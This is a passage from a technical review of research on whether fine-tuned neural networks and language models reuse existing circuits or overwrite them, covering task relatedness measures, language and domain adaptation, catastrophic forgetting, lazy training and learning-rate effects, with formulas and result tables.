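| $a + b + 7$ | 204 | 204 | 224 | 1,356 |
| $a + b$ with the answers scrambled | 560 | 452 | 464 | 1,308 |
| $a \times b$ | 1,940 | 2,324 | 1,988 | 1,148 |

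The two tasks that only relabel the sum are the best case for reuse. Although the answer to $a + b + 7$ never matches the answer to $a + b$, every addition network learned $a + b + 7$ about six times faster than a new network did. Deleting the nearly unused neurons made no difference, presumably because the hidden layers already computed what was needed.

Without the nearly unused neurons, most of the head start on subtraction ($a - b$) disappeared. The spread-out network had no head start, although it added by the same method, so sharing a computation was not enough to speed up learning. Spare neurons can't fully explain the head start either, since a new network has all its neurons free and still took 1,300 epochs. Most likely, the addition network provided something useful, perhaps its frequencies, and the spare neurons provided room to combine it in a new way. That would be partly reuse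 and partly new construction, but Sager and colleagues measured learning speed and did not trace which neurons the finished subtraction network relied on.

The slowdown on multiplication also has more than one possible cause. Sager and colleagues point out that multiplication doesn't share addition's frequencies, but they checked the networks' algorithms only for addition. Long training on any task might also make a network harder to retrain. Testing a network pretrained on a task unrelated to arithmetic would help separate these explanations.

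### Shared parts in two language tasks

In language models, the corresponding question is whether tasks that look different use the same components. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) compared two tasks in GPT2-Medium without fine-tuning. In the first, the name task from the Pythia experiments, the model had to supply the name that was not repeated. In the second, it read a list such as "a blue pencil, a black necklace, and a yellow lighter" and had to name the colour of one object.

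Like the name circuit described earlier, the colour circuit detects a repeated word and uses it to select which word to copy. In both, a group of heads called mover heads does the copying. In the middle step, three inhibition heads in the name circuit steer the mover heads away from the repeated name, while three different heads in the colour circuit pass the mover heads information about which object the question concerns. The name circuit also has a head that lowers the probability of the repeated name.

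The two circuits shared 25 of the 32 heads that appeared in either (78%). GPT2-Medium has 384 heads, so two random sets of these sizes would share about two. Merullo and colleagues also tested two tasks they expected to differ. The task of completing a range of years shared 3 of its 18 components with the name task and 4 with the colour task, and the task of recalling capital cities shared 4 of 16 with both. The 78% overlap is therefore high even compared with other tasks, which is a stricter baseline than chance.

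The model solved the name task every time but chose the right colour only 49.6% of the time. Merullo and colleagues found that the inhibition heads were also active in the colour task, but they attended to all the colours and slightly hurt performance. When the researchers forced these heads and the probability-lowering head to attend to the wrong colours, the mover heads attended less to those colours and accuracy rose to 93.7%. This intervention requires knowing the right answer, so it can't be used to improve the model. It does show that the later heads respond to the inhibition heads in the colour task as they do in the name task, which means the model had a useful mechanism for the colour task but the mechanism did not receive the right input.

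The overlap may not carry over to larger models. Among the ten most important heads for each task, the two tasks shared five in GPT2-Large and none in GPT2-XL. Even so, several of the heads did the same job in both tasks. Merullo and colleagues also chose the colour task because its strategy looked like that of the name task, so the 78% overlap is not typical of any two language tasks.

### Measuring relatedness

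Most measures of relatedness come from a practical question, namely which task to train on first. Vu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring and Predicting Transferability across NLP Tasks*, fine-tuned BERT on one of 33 language tasks, the source, and then on another, the target. If BERT scores $p_t$ after training on the target alone and $p_{s\to t}$ after training on the source first, the relative gain is

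$$g_{s\to t} = \frac{p_{s\to t} - p_t}{p_t}.$$

The best source task of the same broad type as the target task gave an average gain of 5.4% when the target had its full training data and 47.0% when it had only 1,000 examples.

To predict the best source, they adapted a method from image recognition. *Task2Vec* (2019) takes a fixed pretrained network, retrains only its last layer on a task, and measures how sensitive the network's predictions are to each weight. Vu and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on each task first. For weight $\theta_i$ and $n$ examples with inputs $x_j$ and labels $y_j$, the sensitivity is

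$$F_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(\frac{\partial \log P_\theta(y_j \mid x_j)}{\partial \theta_i}\right)^2 ,$$

a diagonal entry of the Fisher information matrix. Averaging these values within each layer gives a list of numbers, the task embedding, and the cosine similarity of two embeddings measures how far the two tasks depend on the same parts of the network.

With 1,000 target examples, Vu and colleagues ranked the 32 possible sources for each target. A random ranking would put the best source at position 16.5 on average. Ranking them by embeddings put it at 4.0 for question answering, 4.4 for labelling each word in a sentence, and 8.2 for classification. Ranking them by dataset size put it at 13.6, 20.3 and 9.8, respectively. *Fishers for Free?* (2025) used the same test, with newly fine-tuned BERT models, to evaluate a way of estimating the Fisher values with less computation, from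 squared gradients that the optimiser already stores during training.

The embeddings missed some surprising cases. For example, training BERT to tag parts of speech helped it greatly on DROP, a reading test that requires sums and comparisons. The squaring in the formula removes the sign, so tasks that need a weight to move in opposite directions can look alike. Cosine similarity is also symmetric, while the gain from training on task A before task B can differ from the gain from training on B before A.

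The gradient of the loss, which gives the direction in which each weight affects the error, keeps the sign. For gradients $g_A$ and $g_B$ on two tasks, the similarity is

$$\cos(g_A, g_B) = \frac{g_A \cdot g_B}{\lVert g_A\rVert\,\lVert g_B\rVert}.$$

A small training step of size $\eta$ on task A changes the loss on task B by about $-\eta\, g_A \cdot g_B$, where $g_A$ and $g_B$ are the gradients of the two losses. The step should therefore help on B if the cosine between the gradients is positive and hurt if it is negative. This approximation holds only for small steps. For a whole run, one can compare the total weight changes $\theta_A - \theta_0$ and $\theta_B - \theta_0$ from the same base model $\theta_0$. Neither comparison identifies a mechanism. Two runs may change the weights in similar ways because both teach the same answer format, and two runs that build the same algorithm in different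 neurons may have a cosine near zero.

Circuit overlap comes closer to measuring how related two tasks are, but it is also affected by their format. In the Gemma-2 models, Li and Subramani found that Boolean logic and the name task had identical circuits of heads and MLP blocks, though the tasks seem to have little in common. With relevance patching, the circuits for copying a colour and for answering science questions, which share a multiple-choice format, had a Jaccard overlap of 0.46 to 0.86.

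*Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (2026) adds a functional measure. It runs the model on task A while keeping only the edges of task B's circuit intact, and replaces the activations on all other edges with those from an altered prompt. The resulting faithfulness $F(A,B)$, divided by the score $F(A,A)$ of task A's own circuit, indicates how well B's circuit can perform task A. This ratio can be high even when the two circuits share few edges. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, circuits with different edges for the same task, subject-verb agreement, transferred with an efficiency of 0.94 to 0.99. But *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* reports variants of one task whose circuits failed to transfer in either direction.

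A circuit can transfer to a new task just because both tasks call for the same kind of answer. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) took attention heads selected on symbolic prompts and tested them on prompts in ordinary language. The positive effects support partial reuse, but both kinds of prompt ask for a yes or no, so the heads may weigh the evidence in both cases or only help produce the answer. The paper warns against assuming either that a mechanism will be reused in a new setting or that it won't.

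### When the neighbouring mechanism is the wrong one

In *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, Li, Sen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models of up to 7 billion parameters on judging sentiment, answering questions or translating, then tested each on a different kind of task that it had not been tuned for. Performance on the other task usually fell, and across 24 pairs it fell further when the two tasks shared more of their most important components. If related tasks led to useful reuse, more circuit overlap should have meant more benefit from fine-tuning.

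Freezing the shared components during fine-tuning recovered part of the loss, which suggests that changes to those components caused some of the damage. Freezing the same number of components outside the overlap would show how much of the recovery comes from letting the model change less. In these pairs, fine-tuning apparently reused the old components and adapted them to the new task, which made the model worse at the old one.

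Damage does not necessarily rise steadily as tasks become more similar. *Maslow's Hammer for Catastrophic Forgetting* (Lee, Sarao Mannelli and colleagues, 2022) studied a network with two hidden units that learned two tasks in turn, each needing only one unit. The similarity of the tasks was set by a number $V$, the overlap between the weights of the small networks that generated the correct answers. Each task had its own output weights, so the network could have learned both perfectly by using a different unit for each.

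When the tasks were unrelated ($V = 0$), training mostly left the first unit alone and used the idle one. When they were identical ($V = 1$), it kept using the first unit, which caused little forgetting. Forgetting was worst at intermediate similarity, where training used both units and turned the first partly towards the new task and away from the old one. Lee and colleagues named the idea after Abraham Maslow's remark that someone who has only a hammer will treat everything as a nail. They also found evidence for this account in image networks trained on mixtures of two datasets. The results may not carry over to language models, which have many more units and seldom have separate output weights for each task.

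A model may also fail to reuse a mechanism that would suit the new task if the new inputs look too different to activate it. *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?* (2026) trained models on text that favoured rules based on sentence structure over rules based on word order, and then on a second body of text. The learned preference carried over when the two stages shared their vocabulary and almost vanished when they shared none. When both stages were in English, a small shared vocabulary was enough for the preference to recover late in training.

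The letter-counting experiments show that fine-tuning can settle on a wrong mechanism when the tasks are close in every sense. Counting a's and counting b's use the same strings and the same kind of answer, and probably similar steps. This closeness made it possible to count the a's and add one as a shortcut. In Sager and colleagues' networks, by contrast, the answers to addition and subtraction differ on 930 of the 961 pairs, so repeating the old answer would fail almost at once. Whether fine-tuning settles on a wrong neighbouring mechanism probably depends less on how close the tasks are than on whether the fine-tuning data include enough cases where the old and new answers differ.

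## Adapting a model to a new language or subject domain

Moving a model to a new language is a natural test of reuse, because the task can stay the same while almost every word changes. A model that can already tell favourable Indonesian reviews from unfavourable ones, for example, needs no new method to do the same in Javanese. If fine-tuning reuses mechanisms, it should leave the core of the sentiment circuit alone and change only how the model reads the new words and, when it has to write in the new language, how it produces them. Moving to a subject such as medicine is a less clean test, since the model has to learn new facts as well as new wording.

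### One task in two languages

Fine-tuning can carry a circuit over to another language only if the circuit is usable in both. In *The Same But Different*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024) tested this in BLOOM-560M, a small multilingual model, without fine-tuning it. They gave it the name task in English and Chinese and recorded how often each attention head made a large contribution. These frequencies had a correlation of 0.72 between the two languages, compared with 0.48 between the English name task and a control task about English verb tenses. They then used path patching, a relative of activation patching that tests particular connections, and found that mostly the same heads did the same jobs in both languages.

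They also compared GPT-2 Small, trained on English, with a Chinese model of the same architecture, a distilled version of CPM. Both models follow largely the same steps for the name task as the models described earlier, though each has a kind of head that the other lacks. GPT-2 Small has heads that lower the scores of names, while the Chinese model has one that lowers the score of the repeated name. Because separately trained models agree this closely, a model that discarded its English circuit and built a Chinese one from scratch would probably end up with much the same algorithm. Evidence of reuse therefore has to come from the heads themselves rather than from a matching algorithm, as it does in BLOOM.

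Zhang and colleagues studied a task that differs between English and Chinese, using sentences such as "Now I walk. Yesterday I also walked." English marks the past tense on the verb and Chinese does not. In Qwen2-0.5B, one group of heads copied the verb in both languages, while two other heads that favour past-tense forms were active mainly in English. Removing the last few MLP blocks cut the model's accuracy at preferring the English past form to the present from 97% to 47%. In Chinese, the share of prompts on which the right verb was the model's top choice fell only from 25% to 24%, though such a low score had less room to fall. The model seems to have a shared circuit plus components used mainly for English, which is roughly what one would hope to find after successful adaptation.

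### Tuning only the sentiment circuit

Nur'aini, Purwarianti and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Transfer Accuracy*, used a circuit to decide which weights to train. They found the heads that Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct already used to judge the sentiment of Indonesian text, then fine-tuned those heads on Acehnese, Buginese, Javanese or Minangkabau, with only 25 to 100 examples per language.

To find the circuit, they first computed each head's average activation over a set of Indonesian examples with equal numbers of each label. For a given input $x$, they treated the difference from this average as the head's response to that input and traced its contribution to later components. If $\beta_{s \to t}(x)$ is the contribution of head $s$ to component $t$, the head's score is

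$$R(s,t) = \frac{\beta_{s \to t}(x) \cdot \mathbf{v}_{\text{task}}}{\lVert \mathbf{v}_{\text{task}} \rVert_2},$$

where $\mathbf{v}_{\text{task}}$ is the direction that raises the correct label relative to the others. A head that pushes hard towards the wrong label therefore gets a negative score. They started from the output, kept the highest-scoring heads, repeated the search backwards from those heads, and pruned the result to about 63 of the model's 512 heads. Training these heads and the model's small normalisation weights updated 2.355% of the parameters (2.410% in the 3-billion-parameter version).

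The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the four languages, the training-set sizes and four random seeds:

| Test | Before tuning | Circuit heads | Random heads outside the circuit | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, new language | 49.8 | 54.4 | 53.6 | 50.3 | 55.3 |
| Sentiment, Indonesian | 73.5 | 69.6 | 70.3 | 73.0 | 62.4 |
| Emotion, Indonesian | 41.3 | 40.2 | 36.1 | 41.1 | 6.1 |
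| Topic, Indonesian | 51.3 | 69.3 | 64.3 | 48.5 | 12.2 |

Circuit tuning came within a point of full fine-tuning on the new languages and lost 4 points of Indonesian sentiment accuracy, while full fine-tuning lost 11. The gains were modest, and accuracy on Acehnese fell from 52.3% to 50.0%. Full fine-tuning did far more harm to the other Indonesian tasks. It scored 6.1% on emotion, well below the 20% expected from guessing among the five labels, so the model was probably answering with sentiment labels. Its perplexity on Indonesian Wikipedia, a measure of how badly it predicts the text, also rose from 14 to 136. Nur'aini and colleagues used the same learning rate and number of passes through the data for every method and did not search for settings that suited full fine-tuning, so a lower learning rate or fewer passes might have done less damage.

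The best evidence for reuse comes from knocking out the Indonesian circuit, by fixing its heads at their average outputs, and testing the model on the regional languages. This reduced accuracy on those languages by 17 to 43%, compared with 2 to 21% for knocking out random heads outside the circuit. The regional languages therefore depend on much of the same circuit as Indonesian, though not exclusively.

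The fine-tuning results are harder to interpret because everything outside the chosen heads stayed frozen. Circuit tuning therefore had to work by editing the circuit, so its success shows that such edits are enough, but not that ordinary fine-tuning would make them. Tuning random heads outside the circuit worked nearly as well, and equally well in the 3-billion-parameter model (58.7% for both). Nur'aini and colleagues call this recruitment, meaning that training gives spare heads a new function. But the circuit was frozen in these runs, so the newly trained heads may instead have learned to turn Javanese text into something the old circuit could use, which would be reuse. Searching for the circuit again after tuning and then running a knockout in the adapted model would help separate these explanations.

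In the larger model, training on the regional languages also raised Indonesian sentiment accuracy from 56% to about 77%, whichever set of heads was trained. That would be odd if each language had its own sentiment mechanism. However, accuracy on the topic task also rose, from 20% to 69% with circuit tuning, so the model may have mainly learned to answer in the expected format.

Circuit tuning also needs the model to have the relevant skill already. On a harder task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, the 1-billion-parameter Llama scored only 47% in English after preliminary training. Guessing would score 33%. Circuit tuning then raised its average on Thai, Vietnamese, Spanish and Chinese only from 44.4% to 46.8%.

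### When a new language damages an old skill

Developers who want a model to use a new language well usually continue pretraining it on billions of words in that language. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models under Continued Pretraining for Language Adaptation*, Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe (2025) did this with Llama 2 7B, whose original training text was almost all English. They trained one copy on Basque alone and another on a mixture of Basque and English that was 20% English. To measure a skill that doesn't depend on a particular language, they wrote a test in which the model sees a few lists of numbers or letters, each followed by one of its members, and must infer the rule, such as "pick the smallest".

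The Basque-only copy's accuracy on this test fell from 45% to nearly zero within the first few steps, then recovered to 20% by the end of training. The copy also trained on English finished at 43%. Both predicted Basque text about equally well, with perplexities of 3.6 and 3.4. But the Basque-only copy scored only 29% on Basque multiple-choice questions, compared with 34% for the other copy and 27% for the original model. It had learned Basque but lost much of its ability to pick up a task from examples, which those questions also require.

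The Basque-only copy's weights moved much further than the other copy's, mostly early in training. By the hundredth step, they were seven times as far from their starting values. English was needed only at the start, since including it in just the first 10% of training worked about as well as including it throughout. Elhady and colleagues attribute the loss of the skill to the sudden change in the training text. They did not look for the circuit behind the skill, so the partial recovery could have come from rebuilding that circuit or from uncovering one that had survived.

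However, Llama 3.1 8B, which predicted Basque far better to begin with, kept its score of 41% even without English. Familiarity with Basque doesn't fully explain this result, because Gemma 2 9B started with almost the same Basque perplexity and fell from 52% to 44%. Adding English didn't always protect the skill either. When Llama 2 learned Arabic, its score dropped to 33% with English and 24% without.

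Ahuja and Blevins (2026), in *Specializing Without Forgetting*, looked for the layers where the damage occurs. They continued pretraining Gemma-3-4B on 32 languages from five families. The model trained on all 32 languages dropped from 69.9% to 60.2% on a multiple-choice reading test, with losses of 6.6 to 12.3 points depending on the family. Separate models trained on one family each averaged 69.6%. The joint model was also trained on five times as much text as each single-family model, and on a different schedule, so mixing the families may not have caused the loss.

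They then put some of the joint model's layers back to their original weights and left the others as trained. Layers are numbered from 0 to 33, and the translation score measures the overlap of characters with a reference translation on a scale of 0 to 100:

| Layers restored | Change in reading accuracy (points) | Change in translation score |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | +2.2 | +0.3 |
| 5–10 | +4.1 | +0.8 |
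| 10–15 | +5.9 | −3.5 |
| 27–32 | +0.4 | −18.5 |

The late layers seem to contain much of what the model learned about producing text in the new languages, and changes in the middle layers did most of the harm to comprehension. This broadly fits the idea that adaptation should change a model's inputs and outputs and leave the middle alone. But restoring layers 10 to 15 also lowered the translation score, so training had made useful changes there too.

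Freezing layers 10 to 15 while training on a single family gave a more direct test. Average perplexity on the new languages fell from 10.2 to 7.6, nearly as low as the 7.3 reached without freezing, and reading accuracy rose to 71.1%, slightly above the original model's. The model could therefore learn the languages while using those six layers unchanged. But protecting comprehension may not have depended on which layers were frozen, since averaging the weights of the five single-family models also gave 71.1%, although with a much higher perplexity of 9.1.

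Which layers forget most may also depend on the model and the training method. *Continual-learning for Modelling Low-Resource Languages from Large Language Models* (2026) trained on one language after another, using small added modules to help preserve the earlier languages. It found most of the forgetting in the lower layers, while the upper layers showed signs of improving on the earlier languages.

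A language can also leave traces after a model stops being trained on it. *Lost but not erased* (2026) switched the training of speech models from one language to another, by analogy with children adopted abroad. The models' representations of the first language quickly came to resemble those of a model trained only on the second. A small similarity to a model trained on the first language persisted even after much more training. This similarity alone does not show whether the models could use these traces.

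### Facts to store and skills to reuse

New facts differ from skills because a model can't derive them from what is already in its weights. It can apply its existing reading skill to a medical paper, but it can't work out an invented person's birthplace. New vocabulary falls between the two because the model has to store the word but may be able to attach it to a concept it already has.

In *How Do LLMs Acquire New Knowledge?*, Ou, Yao and colleagues (2025) continued the pretraining of four models of up to 1.3 billion parameters on invented biographies, each giving a person's birth date, city, major, university and company. At successive checkpoints, they used EAP-IG to find the circuit for recalling these facts. They judged a circuit by how often the right answer was among its ten most likely next tokens. The models learned new facts faster when they already had some knowledge of the person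 than when the person was entirely new.

The circuits changed in two phases. To follow them, Ou and colleagues measured how evenly importance was spread over a circuit's edges. If $P(e)$ is edge $e$'s share of the total importance, the entropy is

$$H(\mathcal{C}) = -\sum_{e} P(e) \log P(e),$$

which falls as a few edges come to dominate. It dropped quickly at first and then more slowly, with the turning point at epoch 7 in GPT-2 Small and epoch 1 in Phi-1.5, the largest of the four. In the GPT-2 models, heads that move the answer to the end of the prompt appeared in the middle and later layers before the turning point. Afterwards the set of heads was stable, and the lower layers went on building richer representations of the people.

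To test whether the early connections were good enough, the researchers took the edges (connections) of the GPT-2 Small circuit at four points in training and ran each set in the model at every checkpoint. All four sets improved in the second phase, so the model was storing better information along connections it already had. But the two sets from after the turning point eventually performed 54% better on average than the two from before it, so learning these facts also took some new connections. The circuits contained about a quarter of the edges in GPT-2 Small, so they give a rather coarse picture of the mechanism.

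Much of what a model learns from a specialist corpus may be style rather than facts or skills. *MedLLM* (2026) continued pretraining a model of about 100 million parameters on 1.26 billion tokens of medical text. The model's perplexity on such text fell by half, but its accuracy on a set of medical exam questions only rose from 26.5% to 26.7%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. The model had learned how medical writing sounds. It may have been too small to store many of the facts, and since it started near chance on the exam questions, it may also have lacked the skill to use any facts it did store.

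Tanwar, Nathani and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Effects of Domain Finetuning on LLMs*, compared larger medical models of 3.5 to 8 billion parameters with the models they came from. On 100 million tokens of medical articles, mostly the same neurons were active before and after tuning. For the medical models based on Llama and Qwen, and for Qwen's code and mathematics models, they also measured how much of the change $\mathcal{T}$ in each weight matrix lay along directions the original matrix already used:

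$$\mathrm{SSA} = \frac{\lVert U_k U_k^\top \mathcal{T} \rVert_2}{\lVert \mathcal{T} \rVert_2},$$

where the columns of $U_k$ are the original matrix's $k$ strongest output directions. The value was 0.75 to 0.99 for the attention matrices. For the two MLP matrices that decide which neurons switch on, it was 0.20 to 0.46. Tanwar and colleagues conclude that tuning mostly amplifies existing directions in attention and adds new knowledge through the MLP blocks.

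That conclusion would fit the distinction between skills and facts, but the shapes of the matrices could produce the same pattern. The two low-scoring MLP matrices turn a vector into one several times longer, so the original matrix can reach only a fraction of the possible output directions, and even a random change would fall largely outside them. The third MLP matrix turns a long vector into a shorter one, and it scored at least 0.975. Measuring random changes of equal size in the same way would show how much of the difference is due to tuning.

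The medical scores also depend on both knowledge and answer format. The medical Llama model averaged 72% on ten sets of medical questions. Subtracting the whole tuning update restores the original model, which averaged 25%. But the original model answered in the required format only 55% of the time, while the tuned model almost always did. The original Qwen model already used the required format 99% of the time, and its medical version scored only 6 points higher.

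## Learning rate and number of training steps

Some of the damage in the language experiments, including the loss of Indonesian skills under full fine-tuning, may have come from training settings such as the learning rate $\eta$ and the number of training steps $t$.

The effects of learning rate and number of steps are easy to confuse with the effect of how much the model has learned. A run with a tenth of the learning rate and the same number of steps may preserve the old mechanism only because it has barely trained. A fair comparison of two learning rates keeps a quantity such as the final training loss equal, or the product $\eta t$ of learning rate and number of steps, which is how far a weight would move if it changed by $\eta$ in the same direction at every step.

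Small learning rates tended to keep the pretrained mechanism and large ones to overwrite it, both in the letter-counting models and in Lubana and colleagues' image networks. The usual explanation is based on two ways a network can learn.

### Lazy training and feature learning

If fine-tuning changes the weights only slightly, from $\theta_0$ to $\theta_0 + \Delta\theta$, a straight-line approximation describes the new model well:

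$$f_{\text{lin}}(x) = f_{\theta_0}(x) + J(x)\,\Delta\theta .$$

Here $J(x)$ is the Jacobian, which gives the sensitivity of each output to each weight in the base model. In this regime, called the lazy or kernel regime, the outputs change but the internal features that produce them stay nearly fixed. In the feature-learning or rich regime, the weights move far enough to change the features too.

A toy network shows the difference. It multiplies its input by a weight $w$ to get a feature, then multiplies the feature by a weight $a$, and both weights start at 1. For an input of 1, raising both weights by 0.01 changes the feature by 1% and gives an output of 1.0201, compared with 1.02 from the linearised model. Raising both weights by 1 doubles the feature and gives an output of 4, compared with 3 from the linearised model.

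*On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (2018) introduced the term "lazy training" and showed that, with suitable scaling, essentially any model can train lazily if its output starts near zero. A pretrained model's outputs don't start near zero, so whether fine-tuning is lazy is an empirical question.

In the lazy regime, one can write down how a training example affects every other input. A step of plain gradient descent on example $x'$ changes the output for $x$ by about

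$$-\eta\,\chi\,K(x,x'), \qquad K(x,x') = \nabla f_{\theta_0}(x)\cdot\nabla f_{\theta_0}(x'),$$

where $\chi$ is the sensitivity of the loss to the output for $x'$. The function $K$ is the neural tangent kernel. It measures how similar two inputs look to the base model, and it doesn't change during lazy training. Pretraining has therefore already settled which examples will affect which others. This is the closest formal counterpart to reuse, although a lazy update could also form a wrapper.

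Lazy training does not guarantee useful transfer. *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (2026) distinguishes a lazy regime that reuses pretrained features with minimal adaptation from one in which pretraining does not affect the result. Which regime a network enters depends on how its weights were initially scaled.

In an early test on a language model, Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022, *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*) fine-tuned RoBERTa-base on 14 classification tasks with 16 or 64 examples per label. They phrased each task as filling in a blank. After a film review, for example, the model had to complete "It was" with "great" or "terrible". They counted the kernel as solving a task if a classifier built from it reached at least 90% of the performance of fine-tuning. They called the fine-tuning lazy only if the linearised model also achieved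 at least half of the improvement from fine-tuning and the kernel stayed roughly the same.

The kernel consistently solved 12 of the 14 tasks, and fine-tuning was consistently lazy on 8 of them. With 64 examples per label, the kernel scored 89.2% on one set of film reviews and fine-tuning scored 89.7%. On sorting questions by type, the kernel scored 77.8% and fine-tuning scored 93.2%.

Malladi and colleagues proved that fine-tuning becomes lazy in very wide networks if the base model can already solve the task as the prompt phrases it. The experiments only partly support this. On two tasks of judging whether one sentence follows from another, the base model was well above chance but the kernel did poorly, and on two similar tasks the base model was near chance but the kernel succeeded. Awkward prompts may explain some of this. The prompt for sorting questions was only a colon, which gives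 the model little information about the task.

One task from Malladi and colleagues shows how the choice of learning rate can decide the regime. The kernel could sort news stories by topic, so a very small learning rate would probably have been enough. But they chose the rate that gave the best accuracy, which was larger, and fine-tuning with Adam (the standard optimiser for language models) was not lazy. Their evidence comes from a single model with very few examples, and they count the approximation as good if it recovers half of the improvement, which is a generous threshold.

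Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, therefore looked for a way to make fine-tuning lazy. They added a penalty of strength $\lambda$ on the distance from the pretrained weights. For squared-error loss and a smooth model, with $t$ now standing for continuous training time, they proved that

$$\lVert\theta_t-\theta_0\rVert \le 2\,\mathrm{Lip}(f)\,\lVert f_{\theta_0}(X)-Y\rVert\,\frac{1-e^{-\lambda t}}{\lambda},$$

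where $\mathrm{Lip}(f)$ limits how fast the outputs can change with the weights and $\lVert f_{\theta_0}(X)-Y\rVert$ is the base model's error on the new task. Without the penalty, the last factor becomes $t$ and grows without limit. With it, the factor never exceeds $1/\lambda$. A base model that starts with a small error also gets a tighter limit, which fits the idea that strong capabilities favour reuse. But their limit on the gap between the fine-tuned and linearised outputs still grows with time, and too strong a penalty can stop the model from learning the task.

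### Reaching the same loss with small or large steps

A low learning rate does not make training lazy by itself, because enough small steps can move the weights a long way. But the rate can still affect which solution training reaches. Rofin and colleagues fine-tuned four one-billion-parameter models on conversations at a range of constant rates and compared checkpoints with the same training loss. Models trained at higher rates scored lower on six tests of general ability, and their internal representations had rotated further from the base model's.

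To see why, they followed the path of each update during the first 100 steps in one of the models. The rotation grew in proportion to the step length, but the loss fell by less and less as the step got longer. Doubling a step therefore doubles the rotation without doubling the improvement. If the loss along a step of length $\alpha$ is $\ell(\alpha)$, the cost in rotation per unit of improvement is proportional to

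$$\frac{\alpha}{\ell(0)-\ell(\alpha)},$$

which rises with $\alpha$ when the loss curve bends in this way. Most of the difference between rates appeared early in training.

Rofin and colleagues argue that the size of the weight change cannot explain the difference, since all the models reached the same training loss. This doesn't follow, because two runs can reach the same loss with weight changes of different sizes. The researchers also did not measure performance on new conversations, so the low-rate models may have forgotten less but also learned the new task less well.

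That trade-off is clear in the results of Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*. They taught two models facts about 200 invented authors and measured the average change in four general benchmarks. The table gives accuracy on questions about the authors in percent and the general change in points:

| Method | Qwen3-4B, authors | Qwen3-4B, general | Llama-3-8B, authors | Llama-3-8B, general |
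|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 53.5 | 0 | 52.8 | 0 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 83.5 | −9.6 | 83.3 | −9.0 |
| Small learning rate | 65.8 | −1.5 | 69.5 | −1.4 |
| Penalty on distance from the start | 83.5 | −5.4 | 82.8 | −6.4 |
| Rate adapted to the loss | 83.3 | +0.1 | 84.3 | −1.2 |

The small learning rate prevented most of the forgetting but also roughly half of the learning. The last row is Prashant and colleagues' own method, which starts with small steps and lengthens them as the training loss $\mathcal{L}$ falls, setting $\eta = \kappa/\sqrt{\mathcal{L}}$ for a constant $\kappa$. They derived it from a limit on how much one step of plain gradient descent can raise the loss on old tasks:

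$$\Delta\mathcal{L}_{\text{old}} \le C_1\,\eta\sqrt{\mathcal{L}} + C_2\,\eta^2\mathcal{L}.$$

The step length is $\eta$ times the size of the gradient, which is at most a constant times $\sqrt{\mathcal{L}}$. Steps taken while the loss is high can therefore do the most harm.

This is only an upper limit, and it fits the experiments loosely because Prashant and colleagues trained with a version of Adam. Adam divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of its size, so a large gradient does not produce a proportionally large step. The schedule clearly worked, but that may be because it kept steps small early in training, when Rofin and colleagues saw the representations turn fastest.

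### Deleting half the rules of a grammar

Early steps cannot account for all forgetting, because a model can keep changing after it has learned the new task. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models* (Luo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studies this with an artificial grammar, so the exact structure of the data is known. The grammar builds each 16-token sequence as a tree with four levels of rules. Each level has 24 symbols, and in the main experiment each symbol can expand into any of six pairs of symbols at the level below. These six pairs are synonyms, like different phrases with the same meaning. No pair belongs to two symbols, so every valid sequence has exactly one tree, and the grammar allows about 11 trillion sequences.

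A transformer with 12.6 million parameters was pretrained for a million steps on sequences from a grammar with six rules for every symbol at every level. Fine-tuning continued for up to ten million steps on sequences from a reduced grammar, which had only three of the six rules for each symbol. The model saw fresh sequences throughout, so it could not memorise a small dataset.

They tested behaviour by sampling sequences from the model, parsing them with the full grammar and counting how often a deleted rule appeared. This rate starts at about one half. To test representations, they took a sequence that used only kept rules, replaced one expansion with a deleted synonym, and measured the similarity of the model's activations for the two versions. A value near 1 means the model still treats the deleted expression as a synonym. As a baseline for real differences, they replaced a symbol with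 a different one. They also trained a linear probe to read a symbol from sequences with only kept rules and tested it on sequences with deleted rules.

The model soon stopped generating deleted rules almost entirely, first at the bottom level and last at the top. The similarity of its representations stayed near 1 for orders of magnitude more steps, then fell at all the probed levels at about the same time. In between, given a context written in deleted rules, the model could correctly predict a continuation written in kept ones. This ability declined when the similarity did.

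A model examined during this interval would look wrapped, since it has an intact capability that it no longer shows. However, Luo and colleagues did not look for a small group of neurons responsible for the suppression, so they have not established that it is localised. Changing the prompt did not restore this capability, although it did restore the suppressed skill in the letter-counting models. When Luo and colleagues started the model on a sequence that contained deleted rules, it still wrote nearly all of the rest in kept rules.

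### Why the two changes depend differently on the learning rate

Luo and colleagues repeated the experiment at learning rates $\eta$ of $3\times10^{-5}$, $10^{-4}$ and $3\times10^{-4}$. The time until behaviour changed was proportional to $1/\eta$, and the time until the model lost its representations was proportional to $1/\eta^2$.

Both laws follow from how Adam moves weights. Because it rescales the gradient, each step changes a weight by roughly $\eta$, whatever the gradient's size. Write $s_i = \pm1$ for the direction of step $i$. After $t$ steps, the weight has moved by

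$$\eta\sum_{i=1}^{t}s_i .$$

If the data push the weight persistently in one direction, all the $s_i$ are equal and it moves by $\eta t$. If the direction depends only on the random choice of training examples, the steps mostly cancel. The variance of the sum of $t$ independent signs is $t$, so the typical movement is $\eta\sqrt{t}$. The number of steps needed to move a distance $d$ is then

$$t_{\text{signal}} = \frac{d}{\eta}, \qquad t_{\text{noise}} = \frac{d^2}{\eta^2}.$$

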